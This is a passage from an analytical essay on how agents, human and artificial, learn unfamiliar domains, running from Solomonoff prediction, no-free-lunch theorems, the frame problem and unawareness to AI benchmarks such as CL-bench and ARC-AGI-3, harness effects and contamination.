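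The prior also depends on the computer used to define it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts a "natural" universal machine, for which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, for which the reverse is true. After a run of zeros, an agent using the first machine expects another zero, while an agent using the second may expect a one. Similarly, general relativity would be one of the simplest theories in a programming language that had Einstein's equations as a built-in command.

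Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that agents with different machines come to agree as they see more data. That doesn't help an agent that has only three frames. Sterkenburg adds that two agents' priors can give any particular sequence probabilities that differ by any factor, depending on the machines.

These predictions also have a practical problem, since no program can calculate them. Sterkenburg presents a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which shows that every predictor a computer can run misses some pattern that a computer can produce. For any program that gives a probability for the next bit in a sequence, a second program can build a sequence by calculating the first program's forecast at each step and then choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. The sequence has a pattern, because a program generates it, but the first program never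 finds that pattern.

A real agent could use an approximation instead, but it would lose the guarantee of convergence. Neth's dilemma is that defenders can't appeal to approximations to solve the computing problem and also appeal to convergence to answer worries about the choice of machine. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, because any predictor that runs on a real computer counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine.

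He also doubts that the ideal supports Occam's razor. The predictions converge because every computable hypothesis gets some weight, and many ways of assigning the weights would work. So the mathematics shows that an agent with unlimited computing power could learn any computable pattern from enough data, but it doesn't show that simple theories are more often true, or how much a real agent could learn from a few observations.

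### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s, seem to suggest that no way of learning is better than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method is right about all three days in one history, two days in three histories, one day in three histories and no days in one history. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is right half the time, the same as guessing, so expecting today to be like yesterday is no better than expecting the opposite.

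This average counts all eight histories equally, which makes each bowl equivalent to a fair coin toss. Nobody can then learn anything about later bowls from earlier ones, so all methods do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has given a good reason to assume such a world. David Wolpert, who proved some of the theorems, held that anyone who prefers one method has to justify the preference, but they reply that Wolpert has to justify the equal weights.

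Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion, that for any method that relies on the data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method is therefore biased, in that it suits some situations and not others. But people rarely use learning methods with data alone. Many standard algorithms also take a set of hypotheses that the user thinks suitable for the problem, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that once this set is fixed, learning theory can show some algorithms to be better than others.

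A description can provide the second input. If someone mentions that the cook makes oatmeal in three-day batches, one taste on the first morning is enough to predict the next two. The theorems show that a capable agent needs assumptions from somewhere, not that it must fail in any particular domain, such as ethics. Anyone who infers people's preferences from their behaviour also needs assumptions, because different mixtures of preferences and mistakes can produce the same actions.

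### What experiments add

Another way to get past a likelihood ratio of 1 is to find a situation in which the theories predict different results. If masses attract each other, things should weigh about 0.03% less a kilometre up, because they are farther from the centre of the Earth. In an accelerating spaceship a kilometre tall, they should weigh practically the same at the top and the bottom.

Suppose the agent sends up a sensitive instrument that finds the 0.03% difference. Say this reading has a probability of 0.9 if masses attract and, allowing for instrument faults, 0.001 if the agent is in a spaceship. The million frames left the odds of mass attraction unchanged at 1 to 1,000. This one reading has a likelihood ratio of 900, so it brings the odds to nearly even. A second such reading from an independent instrument makes them 810 to 1 in favour of mass attraction.

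Real experiments often need purpose-built equipment. titotal gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who measured the attraction between metal balls in the eighteenth century, and remarks that nobody does such an experiment by accident. Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a rod on a wire that would twist under a very small force, and an enclosure to keep out wind and vibration. Each part ruled out another explanation for the rod's movement.

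Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's was even harder. Part of the evidence came from starlight, which bends by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree) when it passes close to the Sun. Astronomers could photograph this only during a solar eclipse. Because eclipses happen on their own, an agent that can't act on the world may still get the evidence it needs if it knows where and when to look. titotal expects that an AI with the same information could have discovered the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not without the experiments.

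### Thinking of what matters

Solomonoff's prior covers every pattern that a computer could produce, so an ideal agent using it would consider all of them. Real agents consider far fewer possibilities, and they sometimes overlook one even when they have all the facts and concepts they need. AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1960s while trying to make programs reason in formal logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with a program that has two rules. Painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it there. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can infer that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

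The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. But most actions don't change most properties, so in a domain with 100 actions and 1,000 properties she would need almost 100,000 such rules. She would rather have a single default rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this default, because it never lets a new fact overturn an earlier conclusion. Researchers developed other logics that can, and by the late 1990s they had more or less solved this technical version of the problem.

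Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem, about relevance. A robot might keep its beliefs as a long list of sentences. When it takes a cup out of a cupboard, it updates its belief about where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, it should update its belief about the spoon too, but not its beliefs about the teapot, the temperature or the date. Checking the whole list after every movement would take too long, and checking only the relevant beliefs requires the robot to know which ones are relevant.

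When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, which consequences are relevant depends on its task. If it is making tea, it should notice that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it should notice the patch of shelf where the cup stood. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this threatened a regress, because the robot must recognise the context to tell what is relevant, but it recognises the context by its relevant features. Fast search doesn't solve the problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone thinks to search for the two together.

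The robot that forgets the spoon has the facts and the concepts but lacks reasoning ability. People sometimes lack it too, as when a chess novice overlooks an obvious reply. The frame problem is most acute for an agent that stores its beliefs as sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether neural networks, which don't store beliefs this way, avoid it. So the frame problem is a good reason to expect an agent to overlook some things in a complicated domain, but a poor reason to think it would overlook everything.

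The default assumption that most things stay the same depends on the concepts an agent uses to divide up the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his fridge is switched on. When he turns off the fridge, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so an agent that thought in such terms would believe that flipping one switch changes nearly everything.

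Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about learning from experience. Something is "grue" if it is green and the time is before a certain date, or if it is blue and the time is after that date. Every green emerald examined before the date is therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the first implies that emeralds will be green after the date and the second implies that they will be blue. Neth's gruesome machines raise the same problem for computer programs. In these cases an agent has too many concepts rather than too few, and it can't tell from the data which ones are useful.

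### Theories nobody has thought of

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He suggested that an undiscovered planet was pulling on it, and astronomers spent decades looking for one. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the discrepancy.

Astronomers in 1860 had good evidence for general relativity but had not thought of the theory. The agent with the webcam has the opposite problem, because it can list the theory but has no evidence for it. Supplying the theory is a way to tell the two failures apart. A nineteenth-century astronomer given Einstein's equations could have shown that they fitted the existing measurements of Mercury better than Newton's did. The equations would not help the agent, which has seen only an apple.

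The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are often in the astronomers' position. According to Votsis's review of Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford claims that scientists throughout history failed to conceive of theories that the available evidence supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its competitors. In the seminar handout *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, Konstantinou (2022) calls this eliminative inference and traces the worry about it to the physicist Pierre Duhem. Duhem asked whether two hypotheses in physics ever exhaust the options, so that refuting one would prove the other. Ruling out every hypothesis but one proves the remaining one only if the true hypothesis was among those considered.

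Stanford argues from the historical record that since scientists kept missing serious alternatives to their theories in the past, they are probably missing some now. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes this as an induction from the history of science, across all periods and domains, to the science of the present and future. Stanford attributes these failures to human psychology, saying in a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* that people's cognitive faculties are "not well-suited" to exhausting the possible theories. That article disputes his view that the problem of unconceived alternatives is the most important challenge to scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are true or nearly so.

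One reply is that a new theory often keeps much of the old one. Engineers still use Newton's equations to plan most space missions, because at ordinary speeds they give almost the same results as Einstein's. So someone who overlooks the best theory may still get nearly all the practical answers right. Another reply is that an induction across all domains is a crude guide to any particular one. In Go, for example, the rules specify every legal move, so players don't need a new concept to know which moves are available.

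If Stanford is right about human faculties, a more capable agent might do better, since it could search through far more theories. Yudkowsky also points out that Riemann had already invented the geometry Einstein later needed, which suggests that pure thought can provide concepts before the evidence arrives. But Putnam's argument applies to every agent that runs on a computer, so a better search would reduce the number of unconceived alternatives but not eliminate them.

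### Adding a possibility to the list

Economists and philosophers call an agent unaware of a possibility if she has never thought of it, which is different from thinking it very unlikely. An astronomer who gave general relativity a probability of one in a billion could have raised that probability as evidence came in. Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has, so it could not have led an astronomer to the theory if she had never thought of it.

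In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that the standard way of modelling knowledge leaves no room for unawareness. A standard model contains a list of states, each of which is a complete way the world might be. An agent knows something if it is true in every state that she can't rule out. They considered three plausible conditions:

- An agent who is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that she doesn't know it.
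- She never knows, of any particular thing, that she is unaware of it.
- If she is unaware of something, she is also unaware of her own unawareness of it.

Suppose Ann is unaware of X, and let Y be the statement "Ann is unaware of X". By the third condition, she is unaware of Y. By the first, she doesn't know that she doesn't know Y. But by the second, there is no state in which she knows Y, so "Ann does not know Y" is true in every state. In a standard model an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so Ann knows that she doesn't know Y. This contradicts the first condition, so Ann can't be unaware of anything.

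Modellers have got around this by giving each agent her own, shorter list of states. They then need a rule for what she should believe when her list grows. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the odds between the old possibilities the same.

Suppose an astronomer gives a probability of 0.75 to a hidden planet near Mercury and 0.25 to errors in the measurements. She then hears of a third possibility, that Newton's law is wrong, and gives it 0.2. The other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion of 3 to 1, so the hidden planet gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and the errors get 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If she later rules out the new possibility, her probabilities return to 0.75 and 0.25 by Bayes' rule. She had to choose the 0.2 herself, because the rule does not determine how much probability a new idea should receive.

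In Anna Mahtani's counterexample, a visitor is in a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant, who could be the singer. If she gives a probability of 0.2 to the singer being another tenant and follows the rule, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each.

But she had also thought the singer was as likely to be a tenant as the landlord, because Bob was the only tenant she knew of. Now she gives 0.6 to a tenant and 0.4 to the landlord, so those odds have changed. She can keep both sets of odds only by giving the new tenant a probability of zero. A defender of the rule could apply it to "Bob is singing" and not to "a tenant is singing", but would have to explain why the first description takes priority.

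Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a case in which keeping the old odds seems unreasonable. Your partner has told you she is working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being friends. Somebody then suggests something you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair should now seem less likely compared with friendship, because you can see why two friends might meet in secret.

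The suggestion split "just friends", which was already on your list, into friends who are planning a party and friends who aren't, and the first of these explains what you saw. The idea of a party would have been just as reassuring if you had thought of it yourself. So the reassurance doesn't depend on the ordinary evidence that a defender of the rule might point to, which is that the other person evidently found a party plausible. Reverse Bayesianism therefore seems to work when a new idea doesn't affect the relative merits of the old ones, and the agent has to judge whether it does.

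In the party example, one sentence was enough to supply the missing concept because you already understood parties and secrets and only had to combine them. An idea that requires new mathematics takes much longer to explain, and a briefing can't include an idea that nobody has had yet.

### When the list may be incomplete

An agent can sensibly believe that there are things it hasn't thought of. Under the conditions that Dekel and his colleagues used, though, it can't know that it is unaware of a particular thing. The simplest precaution is to set aside some probability for possibilities it hasn't listed.

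*Bayes’ rule, odds form* gives an example with three murder suspects. Reverend Green has a prior probability of 80%, Miss White 8% and Colonel Mustard 4%, which leaves 8% for other hypotheses. The murderer used a wrench. If guilty, the three suspects would have used one with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 30%, respectively. Multiplying the prior odds of 20 to 2 to 1 by these probabilities gives 12 to 1.8 to 0.3, or 40 to 6 to 1.

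These odds aren't enough to calculate the probability that Green is guilty, because that also depends on how likely an unlisted murderer was to use a wrench. Nobody can work that out without knowing who the person might be, but the detective can still check the extremes. The probability that Green is guilty is 85% if an unlisted murderer would never have used a wrench, and 75% if they certainly would have. He remains the main suspect either way, so her ignorance matters little here.

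Omitting a hypothesis does more harm when every hypothesis on the list predicts the evidence badly. Suppose that in a separate case with the same prior probabilities, the detective finds a clue that each of the three suspects had only a 1% chance of leaving. If she guesses that an unlisted murderer would have had a 50% chance of leaving it, the probability that the murderer is unlisted rises from 8% to 81%. The 81% depends on her guess, but the low figures for the named suspects are a good reason to look for new ones. The long, fruitless search for a planet near Mercury was a similar reason to look for a new explanation.

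An agent can look for signs that its list of theories is incomplete by testing those theories on data it did not use to form them. In Yudkowsky's story, scientists show brilliant students only the first 32 rows of a grid, then check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Bad predictions suggest that something is missing, but good ones don't prove that the list is complete, since a theory the agent hasn't thought of may make the same predictions.

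Past surprises can also help an agent decide how much probability to set aside. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that an agent can reasonably estimate the chance that its next observation will be of a new kind by taking the share of its past observations whose kind it has seen only once. If a naturalist has identified 1,000 beetles and 30 of them are the only ones of their species in her collection, the chance that the next beetle will belong to a species she hasn't found before is about 3%. This works if she keeps collecting in the same way in the same place. An agent entering an unfamiliar domain has no such record, and its record from other domains may mislead it.

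An agent that suspects it is missing a concept can ask people who know the domain what it has overlooked, which is often faster than trying to invent the concept itself. It can also prefer actions it can undo. An executor who suspects that he has misunderstood a country's inheritance law can leave the money in the bank until a local lawyer has read the will. But the heirs may need the money, so he still has to judge how likely it is that he has missed something important.

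## Tests of AI systems in unfamiliar domains

Researchers test AI systems in unfamiliar domains by giving them a reference text, a familiar task with altered rules, or a game without instructions, or by withholding anything written after a certain date. Most of these systems are language models trained on much of what people have written, so it is hard to find a domain that is new to them.

### Learning from a reference text

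Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct one. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned the language from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

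*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) tested the book's example sentences separately from its explanations and found that the examples produced almost all of the improvement the models had seemed to gain by reading about the language. The human reader may have relied on the examples too, since nobody ran the same comparison on people. These models are now long out of date, but an agent can still do better after a briefing without having used the part that was supposed to explain the domain.

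*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in many domains. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 "contexts", which are bodies of material that experts wrote or assembled. Each context comes with several tasks and contains everything needed to do them. Some contexts are fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country. Others alter real facts or definitions, or come from obscure or very recent sources. A model given the tasks without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of them, so very little of the material was already in its memory.

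When given the contexts, ten leading models of late 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The main results compare the models only with each other, so they don't show how far the models fall short of a careful human reader.

The marking was also strict, because experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria per task and an answer had to meet all of them to pass. If a model met each of 16.6 criteria independently 92% of the time, it would solve only about 25% of the tasks. The criteria aren't independent in practice, but a model could still have learned most of a context and scored low.

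In one test, the model works from the manual for software that controls a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous cargo in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro detected that the command wasn't in the manual and refused to use it. But its safe alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance described in the manual, and did not specify which drone to send or where. The response met two of the four criteria.

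Dou and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type of error, and one answer could have more than one type. Of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misused something in it, and 35% broke a formatting instruction. The stronger models tended to ignore less, but misuse was common in all of them. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

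Models did worst when they had to discover a pattern or work inside a simulation. They averaged about 12% on these tasks, roughly six points lower than on tasks where the context states the rules. In one of these contexts, the model gets measurements of electrons spiralling through a magnetic field and has to find the law behind them. Tasks with stated rules also varied in difficulty. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that required applying written regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks that used an invented mathematical formalism.

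A low score could also result from grading criteria that depend on things a reader couldn't have known. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that, of about 17,500 criteria checked, 95.5% could be traced to something in the task or the context, 0.4% could not be derived from the context, and the rest were too short to judge. In the same study, twelve methods of helping models use the contexts gave only limited gains over simply giving the model the whole context.

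Missing knowledge therefore explains few of these models' failures. Misusing a provided rule looks more like a lack of reasoning ability. Ignoring a rule is closer to the example of the robot that forgets the spoon in the cup, since the model has the fact but fails to identify it as relevant. *CLBench-V* (2026), a version with charts, maps and other images, is designed to separate these errors. Its easiest tasks require finding something in the material, the next level requires applying new information, and the hardest requires learning new knowledge and using it elsewhere.

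### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In base 10, 35 + 48 is 83. In base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, it is 84. Someone who understands place value can do both sums, but someone who has just memorised base-10 sums can do only the first.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on eleven kinds of familiar task with the rules changed. These included arithmetic in bases other than ten, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and programming in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models understood the changed rules. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the ordinary ones.

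The fall in scores counts against the idea that the models had learned a general method and could apply it equally well everywhere. It doesn't prove that they were reciting, because most people would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, at least at first, having practised base 10 since childhood.

Changing a problem's wording can make a model do worse even when the rules stay the same. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the total. In 2025 they found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

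Some early failures of this kind reflect the test as much as the models. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, discusses puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Language models did badly at them, and failed almost completely when researchers disguised the puzzles by replacing the usual words. The essay took this as some of the best evidence that models couldn't reason generally, but conceded that the disguises were unfair. In one version a block could "feast" another block, and in another the relations were named with random letters and digits, which a person would struggle with too.

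The author later added that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles. He called this a significant reason to think that language models can do general reasoning.

CL-bench partly tests whether later models can follow altered rules. Some of its contexts change real definitions or historical events, so a model has to follow the text it is given even where that text conflicts with what it learned in training. But the published scores combine these contexts with fictional and obscure ones, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conflict.

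### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, has built a test made up of 135 small computer games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. It gets no description of the game, not even what the keys do or how to win.

The designers left words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go" out of the games. Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, shapes can be inside one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels combine in harder ways. The designers also checked that, except on introductory levels, a player pressing keys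 at random would complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

Humans can solve every game in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one completed it. The players had no instructions beyond the test's general ones, and the foundation dropped any candidate game that fewer than two of them completed. Many games had six or more successful players. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

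The score depends on efficiency. For each level,

level score = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. A system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A cap prevents a system that finds a shortcut from earning much more than full marks, and later levels count for more than earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

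A single score can therefore hide large differences in performance. A system that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as people gets 25%. One that matches people on the first three levels but never completes the fourth gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, although it understood less of the game.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the foundation's revised April paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 0.50%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and, according to The Decoder, solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. Opus 5 translated some of the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections on its own.

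OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes each picture of the game to the model, sends the model's chosen action back to the game, and determines what the model can still see when choosing its next action. The two Astra scores came from runs on the same set of games that differed mainly in what the model could remember.

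The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Each model selects notes to carry forward as it plays and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer to keep the reasoning from one action to the next and, when the record becomes too long, to condense it instead of discarding it.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every action because the harness discarded its private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, and the oldest moves were also dropped as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from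 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The foundation's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even on the setting with no extra reasoning, but only 62.7% with the Standard harness on the highest setting. Much of the remaining failure with the Standard harness must have come from Astra losing track of what it had already worked out, rather than from being unable to work out the rules.

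According to The Decoder, the foundation replied to OpenAI that a shared harness without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. The foundation also thinks a future machine with general intelligence should be able to cope with the Standard harness. That may be right, but the adapter is closer to the conditions people had when they took the test, because they could remember what they had done. They had no notepad either, but they had little need for one to recall their last plan.

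Some harnesses are built around particular games and may contain strategies that people devised, so those people are partly responsible for the harness's success. General memory settings don't contain strategies for any particular game. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games, then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness.

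TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for two months.

Other companies have since caught up. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize publishes results from both harnesses, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The list gives GPT-6's September score as 99.95%, so the newest scores probably come from adapters too.

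### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which it defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system can be highly skilled because its builders gave it enormous practice or programmed the solution into it. Skill gained in either way does not show that the system would learn something else quickly.

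AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, less than a hundredth as many. By Chollet's standard, AlphaZero is extraordinarily skilled but learns inefficiently, at least if one counts only games of Go. However, AlphaZero began with random settings, while a person who takes up Go has already spent years learning about space, planning and other people.

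The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The square in the scoring formula reflects this definition. In a 2025 preview of the test, the two best entries mostly searched for a win by trying as many actions as they could, and the better one scored 12.58%.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It concluded that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

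OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on this measure in the public games, which are easier than the private games used for Astra's score. So Astra learned the private games from fewer interactions than a typical person needs.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score also does not account for how much a model has already read. People bring years of experience to the test, but they have not read a large part of the internet. Whether Astra learns more efficiently than a person therefore depends on whether one counts actions, money or everything the learner has ever experienced.

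### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or very similar ones, in a model's training data. A score on a contaminated test partly measures memory. For example, according to the Yale Review essay, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

Keeping a test's questions secret solves only part of the problem. Before the games, the ARC Prize Foundation used puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025 the best models scored 3.0% on the second edition of these puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In November 2026 GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

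The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles of the same type, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. This works even if none of the secret puzzles leak. The foundation found a clue when it tested Google's Gemini 3. The model received the grids as plain numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. In its reasoning, it still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the puzzles use for those numbers.

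This shows that the model had probably seen a lot of material about the puzzles, but not that it knew any answers. The newer games test how far skill at the puzzles carries over. The table gives some of the foundation's results from autumn 2026.

| Model | First puzzles | Second puzzles | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
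| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost equally on the puzzles, but one scores 72% on the games and the other less than 3%. Training on similar puzzles could have produced this pattern. The games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles don't, and the two models may have used different harnesses. Still, no one could have predicted such a large gap on unfamiliar games from the puzzle scores alone.

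The games may now have the same problem. The foundation made the secret games deliberately different from the public ones, and tested new games for similarity by checking whether one short program could solve two of them. But companies have had the public games since March 2026 and could have trained models on thousands of invented ones. The foundation recognises this risk and tries to discount scores from systems specially prepared for the test. It describes Astra as real progress towards generalisation. It does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

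### Knowing only the past

A stricter way to keep the answers out of the training data is to train the system only on text written before anyone knew them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether a system that knew only what Einstein knew could have come up with general relativity. This would directly test whether a machine can conceive of a theory that people haven't thought of yet.

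Researchers have begun to train models on old text. Ranke-4B is a family of models whose training data end at various dates between 1913 and 1946. Its makers wanted to study how people of those times saw the world, not to reproduce later discoveries. The models have about 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with about 175 billion for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. If a model that small failed to discover general relativity, the reason might be its size rather than that language models cannot form new concepts. Training a much larger one is difficult because far less text survives from before 1915 than people have written since.

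If a model succeeded, the result would also need careful checking. Old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes that could reveal general relativity, as could a scanned page with the wrong date. The questions themselves can reveal too much. Asking a model to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit shows it which of thousands of small puzzles in the physics of 1914 mattered, and asking whether gravity might be a property of space and time gives it most of the remaining answer.

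Today's models can take an easier version of the test, because their training data also ends at a certain date. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's success in a daily challenge from Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, a sequel usually shares a good deal with the original game, which people have written about at length.

Unsolved problems in mathematics are better evidence, because their solutions can't be in the training data. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks that stay connected when any one link is removed. The conjecture is that every such network has a set of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. Assuming that the proof is correct, the model can't have copied it from its training data. But the model didn't have to learn a new domain, because mathematicians had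 already supplied the concepts and stated the question.

### Do models recombine or generalise?

Some researchers think models achieve such successes by recombining their training data. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites Chollet as a defender of this view in 2024. He argued that language models seem to reason only because they have seen so many problems that they can match nearly any new one to a familiar pattern. If he is right, a model's performance should collapse as tasks get farther from its training data, no matter how large the model becomes.

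Others think that training teaches language models something more general. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network that predicts text well has to learn about the world the text describes. GPT-3 is an early example that fits this view. It learned mostly from English but could translate between languages, which hardly anyone had predicted. A mathematical proof also shows that the type of network behind language models can carry out general reasoning if it writes out its steps, although it doesn't show that training produces such a network.

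A person can accept parts of both views. By late 2025, Sutskever was saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Chollet's foundation credits reasoning models with some ability to handle new problems. In an early 2026 paper, it argues that these models can automate a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It says that outside such domains, their reasoning remains tied to what they know in a way that human reasoning isn't.

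The 2025 models in CL-bench solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the contexts and up to 24% once they could read them, so they did learn some new material from a single reading. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the recombination view, which holds that models can only adapt solutions to whole problems they have seen. Astra's scores are even harder to reconcile with that view, unless OpenAI trained Astra on games so similar to the secret ones that it hardly had to learn anything during the test.

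Other results are hard to reconcile with the view that models generalise as people do. An irrelevant remark about small kiwis can change a model's answer to an addition problem, though it shouldn't matter to someone who understands addition. Two models that were equally good at one kind of abstract puzzle differed by 70 points on another test of abstract reasoning. But most of the evidence from altered tasks is about models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones may not fail in the same way.

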